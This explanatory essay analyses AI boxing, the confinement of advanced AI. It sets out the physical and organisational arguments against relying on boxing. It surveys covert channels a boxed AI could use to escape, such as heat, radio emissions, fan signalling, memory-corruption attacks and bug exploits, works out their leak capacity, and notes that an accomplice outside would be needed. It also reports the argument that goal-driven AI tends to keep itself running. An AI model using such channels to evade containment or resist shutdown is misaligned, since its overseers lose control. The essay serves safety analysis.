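# Why AI boxing leaks: the physical and the organisational argument

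## What boxing is, and the two arguments against relying on it

AI boxing, also called AI confinement or containment, means running an AI so that it can learn about and affect the outside world only through channels its operators allow. The box may be a locked room containing one computer, a layer of software between the program and the rest of the machine, or both. People have proposed boxing mainly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people or better, and especially for superintelligent systems, which would far exceed human ability.

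There are two arguments against relying on boxing. The physical argument is that every program runs on a machine that is part of the world, so nothing can completely cut the program off from the world. The organisational argument is that boxing protects the world only if everyone able to build a dangerous AGI does it, and no one can make that happen. Each argument rests on four separate claims, and someone could accept three of them and reject the fourth.

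### Why anyone wants a box

The developers of a new AGI do not know what it will try to do. The computer scientists Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) expect a prudent team to test the system heavily before using it. But testing a system as clever as its testers may itself be unsafe. They point out that some natural ways of giving an AGI goals also give it reasons to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet or try to persuade its developers to act in its favour. A box is a test environment meant to contain these risks.

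The system need not be hostile to be dangerous. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposed safeguards, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) report an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a system pursuing nearly any goal efficiently will tend to acquire resources and keep itself running, because both help with almost any goal. Such a system could endanger people if it is also indifferent to their survival. Careful design does not remove the worry, because nobody has specified human values precisely enough to put them into a machine.

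A more hopeful use of boxing is the "oracle", a confined AI that only answers questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the longer paper *Thinking Inside the Box* by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012), argues that a safe oracle is strictly easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a free-acting AI to follow their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

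The same paper describes what such a box might look like. The computer sits in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), surrounded by inert gas or a vacuum. It has no mechanical arms and ideally no control over anything with moving parts. High explosives surround the cage, with a gatekeeper willing to detonate them, and all of this is inside a concrete bunker. People talk to the AI through text. The paper treats "dumb" precautions as more reliable than clever ones, because an AI might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock with a blinking light but could not kick down a wall without limbs.

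Two components of boxing come from ordinary computer security. A sandbox is a software environment that restricts which files and other programs a program can reach and how much memory it can use. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and other computers. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) wrote guidelines for building sandboxes that could hold programs of any level of intelligence. They were concerned about information leakage, cyberattacks from inside the container, and social engineering, which means getting people to break their own rules. An air gap helps a good deal against cyberattacks but does very little against social engineering, because the person reading the screen is on the same side of the gap as the AI.

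### What would count as holding

Judging whether a box works requires a more precise definition than "only through channels its keepers allow". *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) gave the one that later writers have mostly used. It defines the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the confinement authority has authorised the exchange. An AI that exchanges information without this authorisation has escaped.

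The distinction between legitimate and covert channels comes from a 1973 note on ordinary programs by the computer scientist Butler Lampson. A legitimate channel is one designed for communication, such as a text terminal. A covert channel carries information although nobody meant it to. In *The AI containment problem*, a later essay for general readers, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by varying the fan that cools its processor.

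The definition depends heavily on the word "authorised". An opening is a connection through the boundary that the keepers made on purpose, so that the AI would be useful to them. Anything that passes through an opening with permission does not count as an escape, however much harm it later does.

A box's keepers can aim for either strict isolation or bounded leakage. Strict isolation means that no information or influence crosses the boundary in either direction unless the keepers have authorised it. Bounded leakage is a weaker standard, which requires only that the unauthorised flow stay below a stated rate, such as one bit per second. People who say that a box "works" often do not say which standard they mean, and this causes much of the disagreement about boxing.

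### How the idea developed

One early and detailed box was designed for machines that build things atom by atom, not for AI. In *Engines Of Creation*, Drexler (1986) proposed developing such machines in sealed laboratories that would protect the outside world from them. Layers of sensors surround a tiny work space, and the laboratory destroys its contents if anyone tampers with it. Wires must run through the sensor layers to carry power and signals, and Drexler's notes consider the risk that an escaping machine could eat its way along one. His remedy was to make each wire of the most conductive material available, so that any replaced segment would raise the electrical resistance and reveal the escape. Although Drexler favoured boxes, he recognised early that they have physical channels through their walls.

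In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge read Drexler as proposing much the same for superhuman machines, so that people could safely examine and use their results if the machines were physically confined or bound by rules. Vinge thought this hopeless. He called confinement "intrinsically impractical" because a mind running far faster than its keepers would find some helpful-sounding advice that set it free. Just before that, he had dismissed legal bans on building such machines, because the competitive advantage of automation is so large that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is an ancestor of the social argument, though it concerns bans on building the machines rather than a duty to box them. He came closer when he discussed built-in rules. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would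 leave a machine weaker than its unfettered rivals, and that human competition would favour the rivals.

The philosopher David Chalmers was at first more hopeful. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of a talk Chalmers gave that year, lists his rules for keeping a runaway growth of machine intelligence under control. He proposed creating the AI in a simulated world, allowing no "red pills" (ways out of the simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*), giving it no external input, and going slowly. Chalmers presented this as both the most plausible route to superintelligence and the safest. By the following year he had concluded that a truly leakproof version could not be achieved, because merely watching a simulated world lets information out of it, but he still thought an imperfect version was worth having.

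After that the aims became more modest. Yampolskiy approached Chalmers's problem as one of computer security and proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from superintelligence while people got some benefit from it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom treated the box as one layer among several, alongside traps to catch the AI misbehaving and work on its motives. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* states that boxing alone does not make a superintelligent AI safe. It still recommends boxing, because imperfect precautions are useful and because keeping an AI away from any manufacturing base closes off many ways to escape.

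Most of this work is about whether a box would hold, and much less of it is about a second project that doesn't use one. The survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy covers the two subjects separately. It discusses confinement under external constraints on an AGI, and notes under regulation that a single uncooperative nation might be enough for catastrophe. Sotala and Yampolskiy list both confinement and regulation among the more promising proposals for the medium term.

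### A body in the computer

The hardware argument depends on the idea that an AI in a computer already has a body, namely the computer, yet this idea is surprisingly rare in the history of boxing. Chalmers, by contrast, proposed the simulated world as an alternative to building AI in embodied form. A footnote in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* may be the earliest passage to address the point directly. It considers the objection, from a hypothetical believer in embodiment, that an AI without a body is impossible, and replies that this makes no difference because an embodied AI can also be kept in a box and interact with the outside only through questions. The footnote comes close to the first premise of the physical argument but draws the opposite conclusion.

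In the physical argument against relying on boxing, "embodiment through hardware" means only that a running program is a physical process in a machine, whether or not it controls a robot. The term can be confusing because in robotics and the study of the mind, "embodiment" usually means more than having hardware. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that it cannot be "the trivial fact of a body", or that body's movement through space, and must involve a continual negotiation over what the body does, how it is built and whether it holds together. On that view, a program that cannot move through physical space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than something that walks. The argument about boxing does not depend on this broader meaning.

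### The premises

The physical argument runs as follows.

- P1. A running program is a physical process.
- P2. Physical processes affect their surroundings.
- P3. Some of these effects can carry information or influence.
- P4. A capable AI could use them.
- Therefore strict isolation fails.

P1 is about running programs, which, unlike code printed on paper, are patterns of moving charge on a chip. P2 is that this activity has physical effects outside the chip, which draws current and gives off heat. P3 is that some of these effects vary with what the program is doing, in a way that something outside could detect or respond to, as with the fan and its Morse code. P4 is about the AI's ability to use such an effect, which would require it to discover the effect, gain enough control over it, and have someone or something at the other end.

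Taken literally, strict isolation has already failed by P2, because slightly warming the room is an unauthorised influence, though nobody would call that an escape. This physical point becomes a security concern only with the addition of P3 and P4, and that step depends heavily on the word "capable" in P4.

The social argument concerns universal isolation, the condition that every project able to build a dangerous AGI keeps it boxed.

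- S1. One unboxed dangerous AGI is enough for catastrophe.
- S2. Many projects could build one.
- S3. Boxing costs each of them something.
- S4. Nobody can make them all comply.
- Therefore universal isolation fails.

Under S1, every project has to box its system, because a single exception is enough to cause catastrophe and boxing at nine projects out of ten would not prevent it. "Catastrophe" here can take the definition Sotala and Yampolskiy adopt for catastrophic risk, which is serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. Not everyone accepts S1. Drexler held that safety does not require every AI system to be trustworthy, so long as some are and help people plan precautions against the rest. S2 is about who has the means. Under S3, owners have a motive to leave a system unboxed, because a confined system can do less for them. According to S4,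 no law, treaty or inspector will reliably overcome that motive.

The two lists call for different kinds of evidence. P1 and P2 are claims about physics, so their truth won't change over time, while P3 and P4 depend on engineering and on how capable the AI is. S2, S3 and S4 are claims about costs and institutions, and they could become more or less true as computing gets cheaper or government policy changes.

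The two arguments are also independent. If an engineer invented a box that let nothing out without permission, and gave the plans away, that would refute the physical argument. The social argument would still hold, because some project might find the box too expensive or too slow. The physical argument would likewise still hold if every developer on Earth boxed every AGI and inspectors could confirm it, since each box would contain a physical machine that gives off heat. Only the social argument would be refuted in that case.

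The physical argument is therefore against the claim that a box can be perfect, while the social argument is against the claim that boxes can protect the world. A researcher can build boxes without making either claim. Yampolskiy takes roughly this position. He thinks long-term, secure confinement of AI is unlikely, and offers his protocol in the hope of giving researchers "a little more time".

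## Every program is a physical process: the argument from hardware

The first premise of the physical argument is that a running program is a physical process. Few people would deny this if asked directly, yet much writing about AI treats software as though it had no location. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, calls this habit "computational dualism". René Descartes thought that mind and body were separate substances that met in the pineal gland, and Bennett argues that AI researchers have repeated the mistake with software as the mind and hardware as the body. For Bennett, software is "nothing more than the configuration of hardware". If two computers are physically identical, down to the value of every stored bit, they must be running the same software.

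The reverse does not hold, because a phone and a supercomputer can run the same program although they are physically very different. The strongest objection to P1 starts from this fact. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, but exclude computer hardware from it. They accept that a program needs a machine, but hold that the program's behaviour follows from its internal logic, because swapping the machine for another gives the same final result.

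That is correct about results, but it leaves out side effects. Two computers can add the same numbers and reach the same sum while only one of them hums. The hum doesn't matter to Ma and Narayanan, who want to know what intelligence requires, but it does matter to someone guarding a box. P1 is a claim about the process that produces the result, so being able to swap machines does not count against it.

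In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that the physical and the symbolic are inseparable in living things, whereas computers "maximally isolate software from hardware". Jaeger concludes that AGI is extremely unlikely within the present algorithmic approach to AI, which, if correct, would make boxing it unnecessary. But this isolation is a goal of computer design, and even maximal isolation can be incomplete. It prevents ordinary changes in the machine's physical conditions, such as a warmer room, from altering a calculation, but does far less to prevent a running program from affecting its physical surroundings.

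The argument also applies to AIs without robot bodies. A cautious keeper can unplug the cameras and motors that a robot's builders installed for its software to use. But a program also affects physical parts of the computer it runs on, including the memory, power supply and cooling, and the keeper can't unplug those without switching the AI off. An AI without a robot body can still do harm. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model on a server that earns money over the internet, with a cooperative human who transfers funds and gets it past checks for bots. By their definition it has no body, though it would affect many things outside the server.

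P1 alone does not establish whether AI is dangerous. Bennett even draws a reassuring conclusion from it. How well software performs depends on the hardware that interprets it, so Bennett thinks claims about a software-only superintelligence are unfounded, and that AGI will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed.

### From code to heat and radio

P2 holds that physical processes affect their surroundings. To see how this applies to a program, suppose someone writes a line of code that multiplies two numbers a million times. Another program, the compiler, translates the line into instructions for the processor. The processor holds the instructions and the numbers as patterns of voltage, with a high voltage for 1 and a low one for 0. To turn a 0 into a 1, the chip pushes electric charge onto a tiny piece of conductor, and to turn it back the chip drains the charge away. Each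 time, some energy becomes heat. Engineers estimate the power that a chip uses for this switching with a standard formula:

P = α C V² f

Here C is the total capacitance of the chip's circuits (how much charge they hold for each volt), V is the supply voltage, and f is the frequency of the clock that keeps the circuits in step. α is the average share of that capacitance that the chip charges in each clock tick. The manufacturer fixes C and sets limits on V and f, but α depends on the program. A loop full of multiplications makes more of the circuit switch than a loop that waits, so the chip draws more current and gets hotter. Anyone who can measure the current therefore has a continuous but imprecise record of the program's activity.

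Running a program also produces electromagnetic waves, because a changing current in a wire emits them and the currents in a computer's wires change millions or billions of times a second. If the program repeats some activity at a regular rate, part of the radiation will vary at that rate. Programs also affect one another's timing. When one program fills the small, fast memory next to the processor, another program on the same machine has to fetch its data from further away, and can measure the delay.

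Programmers seldom think about the physics of the hardware because engineers design it so that they don't have to. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how designers break a system into parts they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts may interact, and repeat the procedure at successively higher levels. In a digital chip, they treat any voltage in one range as 0 and any voltage in another as 1, and use a clock to make each part wait until its neighbours have settled. Programmers can then work with zeros and ones without thinking about voltages.

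These layers of abstraction keep physical details from disturbing the logic, but running the logic still has physical effects. A logic gate can give the correct output despite a small dip in the supply voltage, but it causes a small dip of its own whenever it switches.

In a 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues made the programmer's picture a requirement for AGI containers. They wrote that it should be possible to interpret everything an AGI does as a series of pure, deterministic function calls, meaning steps that return an answer and do nothing else. The departures they say a container must prevent include sending signals by radio interference, reading deleted files that are still on the disk, and leaving traces in the machine that last from one test to the next. An air gap does little about most of these. It does not even stop radio signals, because an AGI could send them by adjusting details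 of its own computation. Shielding against such emissions exists, but they note that it is mainly a military technology.

### The least heat a computer can give off

Better engineering could reduce all these effects but cannot eliminate them in any computer that erases information. The physicist Rolf Landauer, then at IBM, gave the reason in 1961.

Take a memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and erase it by setting it to 0. The cell had two possible states and now has one. This lowers its entropy, the physicist's measure of how many states a system might be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. According to the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell lost. At a temperature T, they can only do so by absorbing a quantity of heat Q that satisfies

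Q ≥ k T ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, Landauer's limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased. A computer working at this limit would use about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules to erase a gigabyte, and would have to erase some 180 billion gigabytes to warm a gram of water by one degree Celsius. Real chips give off far more heat than the limit requires, nearly all of it from moving charge through resistive circuits.

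According to Landauer's principle, erasing information has a physical effect outside the memory, whatever the computer's design. This supports P2, except that a computer could in theory avoid erasing anything by keeping enough of a record to run each step backwards. The principle would then set no minimum for the effect. But the computers people actually run AI on erase bits all the time.

Landauer's principle shows that a boxed computer must give off heat when it erases information, but not that the heat carries a usable message. The minimum heat depends on the temperature and the number of bits erased, so someone with a thermometer could not use it to tell one erased document from another of the same length. To send a message, a program would have to vary the heat on purpose, and someone would have to distinguish that variation from other temperature changes in the room.

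### Circuits that used what their designers had left out

The third premise is that some physical effects can carry information or influence. Some of the best evidence that this can happen without anyone planning it comes from experiments in the 1990s and early 2000s in which researchers used automatic search to design electronic circuits.

Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose wiring a computer can change by loading new settings into it. The chip had 64 by 64 cells, each of which could perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to its four neighbours. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson did not allow the clock or external timing component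 that an engineer would normally use, although each cell responded in less than 5 nanoseconds and one cycle of either tone lasted at least 20,000 times as long.

The search began with fifty random configurations. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored it on the difference between its average output voltages for each tone. The best configuration passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 were descendants of high scorers, produced with some mixing between parents and an average of 2.7 random changes each. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input. By generation 3,500, its output looked right on an oscilloscope except for rare spikes, which had disappeared by about generation 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

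Thompson then investigated which cells the final circuit needed. A program fixed one cell after another at a constant value, leaving it fixed if the performance held up and releasing it if not. Only 32 of the 100 cells turned out to matter. Among them were some with no path of wires by which they could influence the output. Thompson suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the shared power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Popular retellings usually have the circuit fail outright when anyone disables these cells. In Thompson's tests, fixing most of them caused only stray pulses or a slight delay. One cell mattered much more. Fixing it degraded the circuit severely, although its own output went nowhere. (Two working connections also ran through that cell, but fixing its output left them in place.)

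The circuit was also sensitive to temperature and to its location on the chip. It worked across the range of about 10 °C that the chip had been exposed to during the search. Thompson went above that range with a 60-watt light bulb and below it by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, and in both cases the output became unsteady. When he loaded the best configuration onto a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

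Thompson found that parts of a chip can influence each other along routes missing from the circuit diagram, and that a search can come to rely on these routes without anyone intending it. However, these influences all stayed inside one chip.

In another experiment, a signal crossed open air. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. The components were ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, with no capacitors, which normally supply the timing. Randomly connected transistors hardly ever oscillate, so Layzell had to give some credit for any strong output, even noise, to get the search going.

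Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from ordinary computers nearby in the laboratory, which were steady enough over the two milliseconds of each measurement to earn a good score. The copper tracks of the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open programmable switch provided the very high resistance that this kind of receiver needs. When someone brought a hand close to such a circuit, its output voltage rose.

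The transmitters in this story matter at least as much to boxing as the receiver, which usually gets the attention. Nobody had programmed those computers to broadcast, but they did so as a by-product of running, strongly enough for a circuit of ten transistors to use the signal. The emissions let one machine influence another with no cable between them, which is what P3 needs. However, they contained no message, or at least the circuit did not decode one.

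Layzell's circuits also came to depend on other things in the room. Some used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their path to ground, and stopped working when someone disconnected it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the power supplies were good and the mains was extensively filtered. When Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency shifted by as much as 30%.

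Ordinary programs on digital computers can also have effects outside the abstractions they run in. Repeatedly accessing some memory cells can change the contents of neighbouring ones, which lets a program alter data it has no permission to access. On Nvidia graphics processors, Lin and Qu's *GPUThor* (2026) produced between 500 and 23,500 times as many of these changes as earlier attacks, including some that the memory's error correction could not repair. Babcock and colleagues cite this kind of memory corruption as a reason why even a carefully designed programming language cannot guarantee that a program stays within its limits.

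### Would an AI find such effects?

The blind search that stumbled on a radio does not by itself show that a boxed superintelligence could do the same, because these searches relied on physical feedback that most AI training lacks. Thompson's computer loaded every candidate onto a real chip and scored what the chip did, roughly 250,000 times. The search also needed a finely graded physical measurement, so that a tiny improvement could earn a slightly better score. In earlier attempts, he had recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a 1, and the search failed.

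Ordinary training includes no such measurement for a language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents. It adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score better, and the score depends only on those outputs. If two versions of a model produce identical text but one makes its processor radiate slightly more, they get the same score, so nothing in the training favours the version that radiates more. Ma and Narayanan's point about swapping machines is strong here. Developers can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another, which they could hardly do if training had fitted the model to the quirks of a particular chip.

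Bird and Layzell argue that a device can develop a new kind of sensor only if it is in the physical world, its components have no fixed function, and those components respond to many different influences. A computer running a language model meets the first condition, but its logic gates have fixed functions, and engineers designed them to ignore nearly everything except their proper inputs. Bird and Layzell also explain that simulations do not produce new sensors, because the programmer has to decide beforehand which influences to include. Training a model in digital arithmetic is much closer to those simulations than to Layzell's experiments on physical hardware.

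Exploiting a software flaw, by contrast, can raise the score an AI is trained on. Babcock and colleagues imagine an AGI that learns to play *Super Mario* for points. Human players have already found bugs that let them run arbitrary code inside the game and set the score to its maximum, and an AGI trained on the score could find them by trial and error. Making the console emit radio signals would earn it no points. The circuit experiments are therefore strong evidence that designers overlook usable physics, but weak evidence that ordinary training would lead an AI to find it.

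In some settings, an AI does get some of the missing feedback. Developers who reward a model for writing faster code give it timing measurements from real hardware, and an AI that manages a data centre's cooling receives temperature readings all day.

A capable AI might also work out what to do by reasoning instead of trial and error. Lin and Qu got their results this way, by studying how the graphics processor handles memory requests. To do the same from inside a box, an AI would have to know which effects it could produce, detect whether it was producing them, and control the computation that causes them.

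A model trained on a large share of published text has probably seen descriptions of how computers emit radio waves, and quite possibly Thompson's paper. But general knowledge is of limited use for exploiting delicate effects, because they differ from one piece of hardware to the next. Thompson's circuit performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip. To use such a faint effect, an AI would need measurements of its own machine. Cruder effects don't require that detail, since practically any processor draws more power when it is busy.

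Sensing is easier for keepers to restrict than sending. A program with a precise clock can detect delays, and one with access to the machine's temperature readings can detect the heat from its own activity. Without a precise clock, temperature readings or any reply from outside, an AI could still send signals, but it would never find out which had worked. That makes learning by experiment close to impossible. This would matter less if somebody outside were already listening and knew what pattern to look for.

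How far an AI can control its processor's power use depends mostly on what its keepers allow it to do. A typical language model that only writes text performs much the same arithmetic whichever word it chooses, so it can deliberately vary little except the length of its output. An AI that can write and run its own programs has far more control because it can make the processor work or wait as it likes, which changes α in the power formula. Babcock and colleagues thought it was not obvious how an AGI would come to run arbitrary code within its own process, but they identified two ways. It might exploit a memory bug, perhaps by "thinking about" a number too large for its own software to handle, or its developers might have deliberately given it the means to modify itself. Many developers now let AI agents run code that the agents have written, since that is a large part of what customers want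 from them. This code usually runs in a sandbox and not inside the model's own process, but it still puts a load on a physical processor.

### Effects too faint to matter

Someone could accept everything so far and still object that an effect too weak to detect is not a leak in practice. If the warmth from a computation is lost in the random motion of the air, it may still count as a physical influence, but nobody has learned anything from it.

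Michael Cohen relied on this reasoning when defending a design for a boxed AI that works in a sealed room with a human operator. In the online discussion of his paper *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), he assumed that information can travel through space only by moving matter, light or gravitational waves. Walls, a vacuum and a Faraday cage would block most such signals. He proposed adding noise to mask whatever remained, such as faint sound through an imperfect vacuum. The energy available inside the room limits the strength of any signal, so enough random motion outside will mask it. Cohen had not done the calculation, but he expected the thermal motion of matter at room temperature to be enough to mask gravitational waves.

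One commenter objected that the "unknown unknowns" were too large a factor. A channel that no human is listening to might still move matter around, or connect with another channel that leads out. Cohen answered that he would be comfortable relying on a proof that escape was physically impossible. The reply was that a proof can only show that escape is impossible under some model of physics, and that a superintelligent AI would quite likely understand physics better than the people who built the model.

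Cohen more or less agreed, but thought it extremely likely that a human or a computer in isolation, with a limited supply of energy, can send information only in the ways he had listed. He thought a proof based on that assumption would still be useful. He also admitted that if his AI discovered a new kind of signal, people outside could not detect it, because they would not know it existed.

The reply about models of physics is sound, and it defeats any claim that a box is certain to hold. But it applies equally to every other claim in engineering, including the claim that a bridge will stand, and it is not evidence that an undiscovered channel exists or that a computer could operate one. The objection about faint effects also has a weakness, because whether an effect is too weak to detect depends on the detector and on how long someone listens. For example, ten transistors on a board picked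 up signals from a desktop computer, which most people would have guessed they could not do.

The laboratory cases also suggest that known physical effects that designers overlook are a greater worry than unknown physics. Thompson's two candidates for the hidden influence were power wiring and electromagnetic coupling. Layzell's circuits picked up ordinary radio waves and small disturbances in the mains supply. Physicists had understood all of these for decades, and Cohen's list of the ways information can travel would have covered them, but the designers had left them out of their picture of the apparatus. Cohen's first description of his box had similar gaps. He put the computer in the wall of the inner concrete box and wrote that only a human body and some clothes would be inside, but he did not mention a power supply, cooling or fresh air. The commenter pointed out that an AI might use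 any of these, as well as the computer itself and the input and output equipment. Cohen replied that the power supply would be in the wall too, allowed for an oxygen tank, and suggested cooling the room, if at all, with ice on the floor.

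## How much can leak: covert channels and their capacity

Computer security researchers have dealt for decades with leaks that nobody can stop completely, mostly by measuring them. The work began with Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program has to read the data to be useful, but the customer does not want it to pass the data on to its author. If the program does its job badly, the customer can see the wrong results, but there is generally no sign of a leak.

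The keepers of a boxed AI are in much the same position as this customer. One difference is that the author of a borrowed program has written it to send out the data and is waiting outside to receive it, whereas a boxed AI may have nobody waiting.

Lampson listed the leaks he could think of and sorted them into three kinds. Storage channels are places where a confined program can write data for another program to read later, such as a file. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's services, can carry more than they should. The program's author has to see the bill, so the program could encode some of the customer's data in the amount charged. A standard form for bills would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it would take far more drastic measures. The rest are covert channels, such as the slowdown that other programs can detect when one program uses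 the computer heavily.

### The price of closing everything

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, a rule that a confined program may not call on any other program. He immediately described it as "quite impractical". Programs depend on the operating system to fetch files, manage memory and share out processor time, and some of these calls happen automatically. Some of the leaks he described used these same services.

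He then relaxed the rule. A confined program may call another program if that one is also confined or if the customer trusts it. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and that trust is justified only if its designers have found and blocked every possible leak. Lampson thought the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite, and that there was probably no rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

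In 1973, Lampson proposed that the customer decide in advance what goes into the covert channels that designers do find. If the customer specifies how busy the program should appear, the operating system can enforce this by slowing the program down or by making pointless requests to the disk. This could be expensive, so he offered a cheaper alternative for customers willing to accept some leakage, which was to limit the capacity of the channels.

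Lipner (1975), in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, connected covert channels with the perception of time, because the program's author reads the signal from delays. Lipner suggested a way to close such channels, but thought that doing so seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook's 2009 lecture slides, *Confinement*). Operating systems could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency.

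Hook traces the problem to shared resources. A shared computer is efficient because one program can use the processor whenever another pauses. To hide those pauses from other programs, the computer would have to give each program fixed turns and sit idle whenever a program did not need its turn. An AI's operators can avoid this problem by giving the AI its own computer, as most box proposals do. But the timing of its answers on the screen and the computer's physical effects on the room could still leak information.

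### Bits per second

Lampson noticed that a noisy channel can still carry information reliably. However small a program's effect on the rest of the system, a suitable code will get a message through, provided the effect is not zero. The rate may be very low. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, had worked out how low. For a signal mixed with steady random noise, the capacity of the channel is

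C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which the channel can carry information with as few errors as one likes. B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the frequency range the channel passes, which limits how quickly the signal can change. S is the average signal power at the receiver, and N is the average noise power in that range. The logarithm is to base 2 because C is measured in bits per second.

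Suppose that a boxed computer has some slight effect on its surroundings, that this channel has a bandwidth of 10 hertz, and that the signal is one hundredth as strong as the noise. Anyone looking at a plot of the measurements would see only noise. S/N is 0.01, and log₂(1.01) is about 0.0144, so

C = 10 × 0.0144 ≈ 0.14 bits per second

The channel can carry about 12,400 bits a day, which is roughly 1,500 bytes, or about 250 words of plain English.

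When the signal is this weak, capacity is almost proportional to signal power. A shield that cut that power by a factor of a thousand would leave about 12 bits a day. If the signal were as strong as the noise, the capacity would be 10 bits per second. The formula gives a capacity of zero only when S or B is zero, and it is very hard to show that either is exactly zero for a machine that draws power and gives off heat.

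The capacity is an upper limit, and a real sender would usually fall short of it. Approaching it takes long and elaborate codes, and the formula assumes that the noise is spread evenly over the frequencies and independent of the signal. Experiments on air-gapped computers have produced rates above and below the one in the example. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) reports rates including 8 bits an hour within 40 centimetres and 50 bits per second at up to 5 metres, and notes that performance in practice is often considerably lower.

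### Copies and messages

At 0.14 bits per second, an AI can't copy itself out. The weights of a large model, which are the numbers that training adjusts, might take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending them would take about 1.8 million years. Even if the model were compressed to a tenth of its size, sending it would take 180,000 years.

If every other way out is closed, an AI could not copy itself out through a channel this slow, but it could still send a message. The channel could carry a 256-bit encryption key in half an hour and a short letter in a day. In a year it could carry about half a megabyte, enough for a substantial computer program, although someone outside would have to be willing to run it.

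The message also needs a receiver who is listening and knows the code. Shannon's formula and most accounts of covert channels assume there is one. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, describe the usual attack as a pair of malicious programs, one to feed secret data into the channel and one to reconstruct it at the far end, and the same spy can supply both.

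An AI that invents a code inside its box has no partner outside who knows it. To receive the message, someone would have to be measuring the right physical quantity close enough to the machine, suspect that the fluctuations were more than noise, and work out what they meant. This is very unlikely to happen by accident when the signal is a hundred times weaker than the noise. However, a listener who already knew the pattern could average over many repetitions until it stood out.

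The need for a receiver is therefore a serious weakness in P4, the premise that a capable AI could use the physical effects of its hardware. The premise is most plausible when the AI has an accomplice, such as an employee who made arrangements with it earlier, or another AI system with access to a sensor. Two copies of the same model could conceivably choose the same code independently, because they would reason about the problem in the same way, but the outside copy would still need access to a sensor and a reason to look for a signal.

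### Where a rate misleads

Knowing the capacity of a channel is not always enough. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, a paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, give the example of a noiseless channel that gets slower each time someone uses it. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third 4, the fourth 8, and so on. After n bits, 2ⁿ − 1 ticks have passed, so the average rate is

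n / (2ⁿ − 1)

This approaches zero as n grows. Shannon's capacity describes the rate over very long messages, so the capacity of this channel is exactly zero. Yet it carries 4 bits in 15 ticks without error. A channel that delivered 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards would also have zero capacity.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed an additional test, the "small message criterion". Under it, designers state how long a message worries them, how quickly it could get out, and how accurately it would have to arrive to do damage. If leaking a 10-bit message would be a disaster, they should ask whether it matters that the leak takes a week instead of a second.

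Proctor and Neumann were harsher about slow channels. They described a channel so noisy that it leaks only a millionth of a bit of usable information per second, which would still give a spy the answer to a secret yes-or-no question in almost twelve days. They argued that slowing a channel usually postpones a breach rather than preventing it, though they allowed exceptions, such as battlefield information that is no longer secret by the time it has leaked. They suspected that the official tolerance of slow leaks was a concession to the poor state of the art, and they rejected the idea that a channel too hard for a developer to remove must also be too hard for an attacker to use.

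Proctor and Neumann preferred separate hardware. In the most extreme version, each level of secrecy has its own computers with no electronic connection to the others, and people carry data between them by hand. The pair called such systems inherently free of covert channels, though they warned that complicated manual procedures would bring accidents and opportunities for malice. The experiments that Park and colleagues survey suggest that "inherently free" was too strong, at least when a receiver can get close. Separate hardware does remove the channels created by sharing a processor or a disk, which worried Proctor and Neumann most.

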